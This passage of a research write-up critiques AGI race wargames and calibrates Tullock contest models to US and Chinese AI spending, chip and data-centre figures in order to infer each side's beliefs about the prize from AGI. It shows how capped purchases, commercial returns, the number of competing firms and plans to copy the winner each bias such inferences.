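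The facilitators helped design the game, used their own judgement to resolve many of the players' actions, and then wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this could bias the results. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so they relied partly on memory, and they describe many patterns with phrases such as "quite a few games" instead of counts. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The finding that governments respond too slowly is therefore partly a result of the rules.

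### What a game with assigned beliefs could show

A future game could tell one team that AGI is two years away and another that it is twenty-four years away. Each session would still provide only one observation, however many people took part, because the players all react to each other. If the sceptical team followed the believers in seven sessions out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, a range that includes the 50% expected by chance.

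Players may also act out a belief without holding it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's. A player whose instructions say that AGI is far away may still suspect that the game is about AGI arriving soon. Paying players according to whether their assigned forecast comes true would help, because they would have money at stake.

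If the organisers of a race game script the players' moves as well as their beliefs, the game can't test how the players, including the sceptic, respond. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses scripted runs for a different purpose, to study how AI systems judge a wargame. Its players follow fixed instructions and never react to a ruling, so the researchers can compare the judges fairly.

Using AI models as players could solve the problem of small samples. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which has AI models play out nuclear crises between fictional states, notes that they can play thousands of games. It also finds systematic differences between models and calls its scenarios "deliberately artificial". A thousand runs of one model would give a precise estimate of that model's behaviour, but researchers would still need to compare it with human decisions before using it to support a prediction about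 governments. Such simulations may be more useful for finding which instructions change a player's behaviour, so that researchers can test the same instructions on people.

### What is different about governments

Laboratory subjects know the rules and often know exactly how far behind they are, but governments have to guess how far their rivals have got and how much extra spending would help. That uncertainty could keep a losing government in the race long after a better-informed player would have quit. A government that quits also has to live with whoever wins, while a contestant who leaves a Kaggle competition can ignore the result. Evidence from these contests therefore probably overstates how readily a trailing government would give up.

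Governments in a race to AGI would also have less experience than laboratory subjects, who can often play many rounds and correct their mistakes, or disk drive makers, which had competed through earlier generations of the technology. No government has been through such a race, so its first choice may depend more on historical analogies and domestic politics than on even a rough calculation of its best response.

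A contest sponsor can also change the incentives. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (2025), Lemus and Marshall find that sponsors get better results if prizes depend on how the contest unfolds as well as on the final ranking. The United States and China have no such sponsor, so they would have to negotiate any change to the rewards with each other.

The largest gap concerns safety. In the patent race experiments and on Kaggle, players who hurry risk only their own time and money, and cannot cause a disaster that ruins everyone else. The role-playing games include that danger, but the simulated disasters do not harm the players.

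## Calibrating the models to American and Chinese AI investment

In a laboratory contest the experimenter sets the prizes, but in the AI race between the United States and China the prizes are unknown and only some of the spending is visible. A modeller can calibrate a race model by choosing parameters that reproduce this spending, and then infer the rivals' beliefs about the prizes. The inferred beliefs are sensitive to the choice of players, spending measure, period and model.

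### Whose money to count

Governments are the players in many of the models, but companies do most of the spending. The big American spenders are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The Chinese ones include ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned telecoms firms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by pointing out how concentrated computing infrastructure and talent are. This concentration is a good reason to leave out third countries, but it doesn't show that American firms act as one player.

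The simplest approach is to add up each country's firms anyway and check later how much depends on it.

### Capital spending

The best-documented measure is capital spending, or capex, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. The four American firms spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Their full-year total could reach $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

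For China, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* expects AI capex of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, up 103%, and compares it with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. That is a ratio of 5.8 to 1. It isn't clear whose spending the Chinese total covers. Rhodium surveyed 13 listed firms, and ByteDance is not one of them, yet Rhodium names ByteDance's plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth. The plan is big enough to matter: The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* reports discussions of up to US$70 billion for 2026, after about US$25 billion in 2025. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.)

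Other counts give different ratios. Goldman Sachs, cited in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, compares more than $750 billion for five American firms with $100 billion for four Chinese ones. Bloomberg, cited in World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體*, counts only about $66 billion for leading Chinese internet companies.

Comparable figures for 2025 have to be estimated. Rhodium's growth rate implies Chinese capex of about 459 billion yuan, or $68 billion at the 6.7 yuan to the dollar that Rhodium uses for 2026. If the four American firms spent as much in the last quarter of 2025 as in the third, they spent about $370 billion that year, 5.4 times the Chinese total. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, which is closer to the actual rate in 2025, the ratio would be 5.8. So the ratio changed little while spending on both sides roughly doubled.

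### Private investment, state money and computing power

Private investment is much more lopsided. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts it at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, or 23 to 1. For 2024, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion, or about 12 to 1. The 2025 ratio may already be out of date. Four Chinese AI laboratories raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 but 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, including share sales to the public, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*.

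Chinese state money is harder to count. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) lists an $8 billion national AI fund and an $11 billion technology fund at a state-owned bank. Goldman Sachs mentions a much larger plan to put 2 trillion yuan into a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year. If none of that spending overlapped with Rhodium's total, the capex ratio would fall from 5.8 to 4. But Rhodium's survey already includes the state telecoms firms, which are likely to build part of the network.

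Comparing the two countries' computing power instead of their spending avoids the problem of prices. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power. If the 10% figure excludes all of them, China's true share would be nearer 15%, and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be about 5 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on China as lower-bound estimates.

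The gap between the United States and China is smallest when measured by data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and over 24 in China. Their figures cover data centres of every kind, and they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
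|---|---|---|---|
| AI capex, 2025 (reconstructed) | $370 billion | $68 billion | 5.4 |
| AI capex, 2026 (Rhodium) | $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 |
| Capex, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | $750 billion | $100 billion | 7.5 |
| Capex, 2026 (narrow Chinese count) | $740 billion | $66 billion | 11 |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | 12 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
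| Share of AI computing power sold since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| All data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that venture capital, corporate capex and public research funding are different statistical categories. They also overlap. As *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains, a cloud company may invest in an AI laboratory that then spends the money renting that company's computers, so the same dollar can appear as both private investment and the cloud company's capex.

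Rented capacity is also hard to count. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre capacity in China, so its own capex leaves out those buildings, and adding its rent to its landlords' capex counts them twice. Chinese firms also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies, so some of the "American" spending in the table pays for computers that Chinese developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has the same limitation because it assigns chips to their owners rather than their users.

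The choice of period matters more for computing power than in a slower-growing industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, roughly half of all AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past nine months, so a total since 2022 consists mostly of recent sales. The latest full year of spending is still a better guide to what each side believes now, because current beliefs could have influenced it.

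### From spending to beliefs

A Tullock contest gives a simple rule for the last step. Suppose side $i$ buys effort $x_i$ at a price of $k_i$ per unit, so it spends $m_i = k_ix_i$. Its chance of winning is $p_i = x_i^R/(x_N^R+x_S^R)$, where $R$ is decisiveness. One more unit of effort raises that chance by $Rp_Np_S/x_i$. In an interior equilibrium, where both sides spend something and neither has run into a limit, the gain from the last unit equals its price:

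$$V_i\,\frac{Rp_Np_S}{x_i}=k_i \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_i=Rp_Np_S\,V_i$$

The term $Rp_Np_S$ is the same for both sides. Dividing one side's equation by the other's gives

$$\frac{m_N}{m_S}=\frac{V_N}{V_S}$$

The ratio of money spent equals the ratio of effective prizes, whatever the decisiveness or the unit costs.

Chinese AI spending does not need to be adjusted for lower construction costs when it is used to infer beliefs. Cheaper construction lets South buy more effort with the same money, but at the equilibrium the ratio of South's spending to North's still equals the ratio of their prizes. The modeller should therefore convert yuan at the market exchange rate, without adjusting for purchasing power. Construction costs do matter for predicting who will win. For that question, Goldman Sachs is right that low Chinese capex understates China's effort because building a data centre costs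 much less there, as is an analyst in The Straits Times who makes a similar point.

The rule indirectly limits decisiveness. At a ratio of 8 to 1 with equal unit costs, the weaker side would do better to spend nothing once $R$ exceeds about 1.1, so the interior equilibrium exists only if luck matters a good deal.

Suppose North spends eight times as much as South. The effective prize is the size of the prize multiplied by the chance that it is possible and by a discount for the wait. North might think the prize is 8 times as large. Or it might think the prize is 3.3 times as large and expect it in 2 years instead of 24, which adds a factor of 2.4 at a 5% discount rate. Or they might disagree only about whether the breakthrough is possible, with North certain that it is and South giving it one chance in eight. All three disagreements produce the same budgets, so we cannot identify the right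 one from spending alone.

The factor of 2.4 assumes that both sides pay at the start. If they instead pay every year until somebody wins, the same two forecasts give a factor of 12, and an 8 to 1 ratio would imply that North thinks the prize is a third smaller than South does. Building data centres is closer to paying at the start, but chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and firms keep buying more, so the right factor is probably somewhere in between. Until a modeller settles when the costs fall, the ratio doesn't show which side values winning more.

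### Spending that stops at a limit

The rule assumes that South could spend more but chooses not to. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100, decisiveness is 1, and South can buy at most 1.23 units of effort. North's best response is 9.9. An observer who applied the rule to this 8 to 1 ratio would wrongly infer that North values the prize 8 times as much as South does. Without the cap, each would spend 25; North spends less here because South can't mount a serious challenge. When South's purchases are capped, the rule therefore gives only an upper bound. In this example, it shows that North values the prize at most 8 times as much as South does, and North could even value it less.

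A ceiling on the quantity of chips has this effect, but a higher price wouldn't, since unit costs drop out. American export controls look much more like a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. US policy can change the ceiling substantially. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

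Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* argues that Chinese firms have been held back less by a lack of capital than by a lack of things to buy. Alibaba may be unable to carry out its plan to invest $53 billion over three years because it can't get enough advanced chips made. Beijing has made the shortage worse by discouraging, and at times blocking, purchases of the Nvidia chips still available to Chinese firms, in order to build up domestic suppliers. A government that expected AGI in two years would be unlikely to do that, so the policy is some evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI that soon, which the spending total alone doesn't show.

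Other sources put more weight on money. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run (*China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026). The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

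Capex doesn't include financing costs, so the rule has to account for them separately. If raising one more dollar effectively costs South $1.50, in interest or in ownership given up, and costs North $1, an observed capex ratio of 8 implies a prize ratio of 5.3.

Recent evidence suggests that chips limited Chinese AI investment more than finance did up to 2025. Chinese AI capex grew by 33% that year, and Rhodium expects it to grow by 103% in 2026 as domestic chip supply rises and access to the H200 eases. But the laboratories' fund-raising shows that finance was also loosening, so this evidence does not cleanly separate the effect of chips from that of finance.

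American firms may also be near a limit. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capex almost exactly matched the $498 billion of cash from their operations. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) describes models in which firms invest as much as they can. If both sides did that, the ratio of their spending would depend on how much each could spend, and we could infer almost nothing from it about their beliefs. American firms can still borrow, however, and five large American technology firms raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of the year.

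### Money that would come back anyway

Much of this spending would make sense without any race. If half of North's spending in the 8 to 1 example is for ordinary business, such as renting out computers, only the other half depends on the prize and the implied ratio falls to 4 to 1. The same answer follows if every dollar improves North's chances and also earns 50 cents back whoever wins. In general, if side $i$ recovers a share $s_i$ of its spending,

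$$\frac{V_N}{V_S}=\frac{m_N(1-s_N)}{m_S(1-s_S)}$$

If South also recovered half, the ratio would return to 8. If only North recovered anything, a recovery rate of 87.5% would make the two prizes equal.

Commercial returns seem larger for American firms. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% in a year, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. In April it had a backlog of over $460 billion in contracted work, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. In China, Rhodium estimates that revenue from the surveyed firms' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's capex.

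Nobody publishes the share of spending that is aimed at AGI. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories, and Google and Meta use part of theirs to choose which advertisements people see. Deducting half of the spending is therefore fairly modest. But Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the same quarter, so its shareholders are still paying now for later returns that may not come.

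### Several firms, and other people's aims

Treating each country as one player has a large effect on the calibration. Suppose four American firms and one Chinese firm all value the prize at 100 in a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1, and each firm counts a win by any other firm as a loss. Each firm spends 16, so American spending is four times Chinese spending even though all five firms agree about the prize.

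To get 8 to 1, the Chinese firm needs to value the prize at 87.5 instead of 100. In a crowded contest, a firm whose valuation is slightly lower has much less reason to compete, and small differences in belief produce large differences in spending. With four firms on each side, 8 to 1 requires valuations of 100 and 80. A modeller who assumes two players would report an eightfold disagreement, while one who assumes eight would report a difference of a quarter. (These are extensions of the standard contest, not published results.)

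The choice of players also determines whose beliefs the rule recovers. ByteDance wants to lead the Chinese market in chatbots and video and to challenge American companies abroad. Its budget reflects what its managers expect to earn and leaves out any strategic gain to China, just as Amazon's leaves out any gain to the United States. Rhodium expects Chinese state investment to stay focused on chips rather than on frontier laboratories, so even the state's share of the total can't simply be read as a bet on AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, and data on private capex can't confirm or refute that.

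### Planning to copy

A laggard can also have a small prize because it expects to copy the winner. Suppose both sides think the winner gets 120. North thinks the loser keeps 20, while South expects to reproduce the winner's system quickly and keep 107.5. Their prizes, the gaps between winning and losing, are 100 and 12.5, so North spends eight times as much. The spending rule works here, but it would be wrong to read South's smaller budget as doubt about the technology, because South believes in AGI as firmly as North does.

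There is some support for this reading. American developers accuse Chinese ones of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a more expensive one. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the AI Index, puts the American lead in model performance at under three percentage points in early 2026, even though private investment in AI is 23 times as large in America as in China. But it is easier to catch up with a published chatbot than with a system that its owner keeps secret, and a government that planned to copy AGI would depend on the winner allowing it to.

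Almost all of these problems bias the estimate upward. Capped purchases, tighter Chinese finance, larger American sales, the greater number of American competitors and Chinese copying each make the spending ratio exceed the disagreement about AGI. The main exception is a cash limit on American firms, which would make the ratio smaller.

### Calibrations in print

Gan's calibration is the most detailed published, but its players are three companies, not two countries. Gan takes the number of companies, the length of the race at full speed (18 months) and the risk of catastrophe (75%) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes most of the other inputs, including that computing power doubles every six months, that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress, and that laboratories put 5% of their computing power into safety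 and discount the future at 0.25% a month.

Gan then works backwards from behaviour, much as with the spending rule. At the assumed pace, a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger would explain refusing a delay that reduced it by 0.0075. Gan attributes the remainder to the contest for the prize. His model leaves income from customers out of the laboratories' payoffs, so the remainder also includes any commercial reason to hurry.

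His calibration can fail, because no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour if the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%. The spending rule lacks this safeguard, since any pair of budgets can be matched by some pair of prizes.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk from racing on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of control. They try values of 0.7 and 1 for the winner's advantage and 0.1 and 0.2 for uncertainty. Their capability gap is meant to combine computing power, research progress and GDP, so a modeller could estimate it from investment data, but they vary it freely. Tan assumes the follower's payoff is close to zero, arguing that the first AGI would dominate every field. *Power Couple?* (2026) uses AI investment from 2023 to 2025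 to set up American, Chinese and European cases, but it models energy supply, not a race. None of these works uses American or Chinese spending to estimate what either government believes.

### Separating size from timing

Comparing spending on assets with different lifetimes would help distinguish disagreement about timing from disagreement about the size of the prize. An AI chip may be useful for about four years, so it helps win the race only if the breakthrough comes within that time. A believer with a median wait of 2 years puts the chance of that at 75%, and a sceptic with a median of 24 years puts it at 11%. For a building that lasts 24 years, the chances are almost 100% and 50%. Leaving discounting aside, a disagreement about timing should make the believer's lead in spending much larger for chips (about 7 to 1) than for buildings (2 to 1). If the two sides disagreed only about the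 size of the prize, the ratio would be about the same for chips and buildings.

The actual American-to-Chinese ratios are 7 to 1 for computing power and 2.3 to 1 for data-centre capacity. These are weak evidence of a disagreement about timing, even though they appear to fit one well, because export controls that restrict chips but not buildings would produce the same pattern. China also built many of its data centres before the AI boom, and vacancy rates are high.

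A better test would use spending that the controls don't affect, such as the salaries offered to researchers on short and long contracts, or the extra amount a developer will pay to have a data centre ready a year sooner. Reactions to news would also help, since evidence that AGI is closer should influence a rival that doubts AGI is near more than one that doubts the prize is large. The best evidence would be forecasts that officials recorded before setting budgets, with separate estimates of AGI's arrival date, the value of winning and the value of coming second. Governments may well have such forecasts but seldom publish them.

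### The range of answers

The table applies the rule to Rhodium's ratio of 5.8 for 2026. Each row uses different assumptions, and the right-hand column shows how large North's prize (before discounting for the wait) must be relative to South's.

| Assumption | North's prize relative to South's |
|---|---|
| Both expect the same date | 5.8 times |
| Same date, and half of American spending is ordinary business | 2.9 times |
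| Waits of 2 and 24 years, costs paid at the start | 2.4 times |
| The same waits, and half of American spending is ordinary business | 1.2 times |
| The same waits, costs paid every year | 0.5 times |
| Same date, four American firms against one Chinese firm | 1.1 times |
| Same date, Chinese purchases capped | Anything up to 5.8 times |

Using 2025 private investment instead of capex would raise the first row to 23. The data support, at most, the conclusion that American firms act as if the effective prize were at least as large as Chinese firms think it is, and even that depends on how much of the American firms' spending would pay for itself anyway.

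Forecasts for 2027 do not narrow the range. Rhodium expects Chinese capex of $193 billion, and Bank of America thinks the large American firms could spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. American spending would then be about six times Chinese spending, almost the same ratio as in 2025 and 2026. A steady ratio could mean that neither side is persuading the other, or that both are spending whatever they can raise.

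The model also gives a value for each prize, but unlike the ratio, these values depend on decisiveness and unit costs. With a decisiveness of 1, equal unit costs and one year's spending counted as the whole effort, the American prize is worth about $6.3 trillion and the Chinese prize $1.1 trillion. Counting five years of spending at the same level would make both five times as large, which puts the American prize at about $32 trillion. Even that seems low for lasting dominance over the rest of the world. Either the people who set these budgets don't believe the strongest claims about AGI, or they can't raise the money to act on them.

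North's odds of winning vary less than the beliefs do. With decisiveness set to 1, the United States wins 88% of the time if performance is proportional to computing power, 70% if it is proportional to data-centre capacity, and 85% if it is proportional to spending. Lowering decisiveness to 0.5 reduces the spending-based figure to 71%. All four figures leave out the possibility that a laggard with good engineers gets more from each chip, which Chinese developers have been trying to do since the export controls began.
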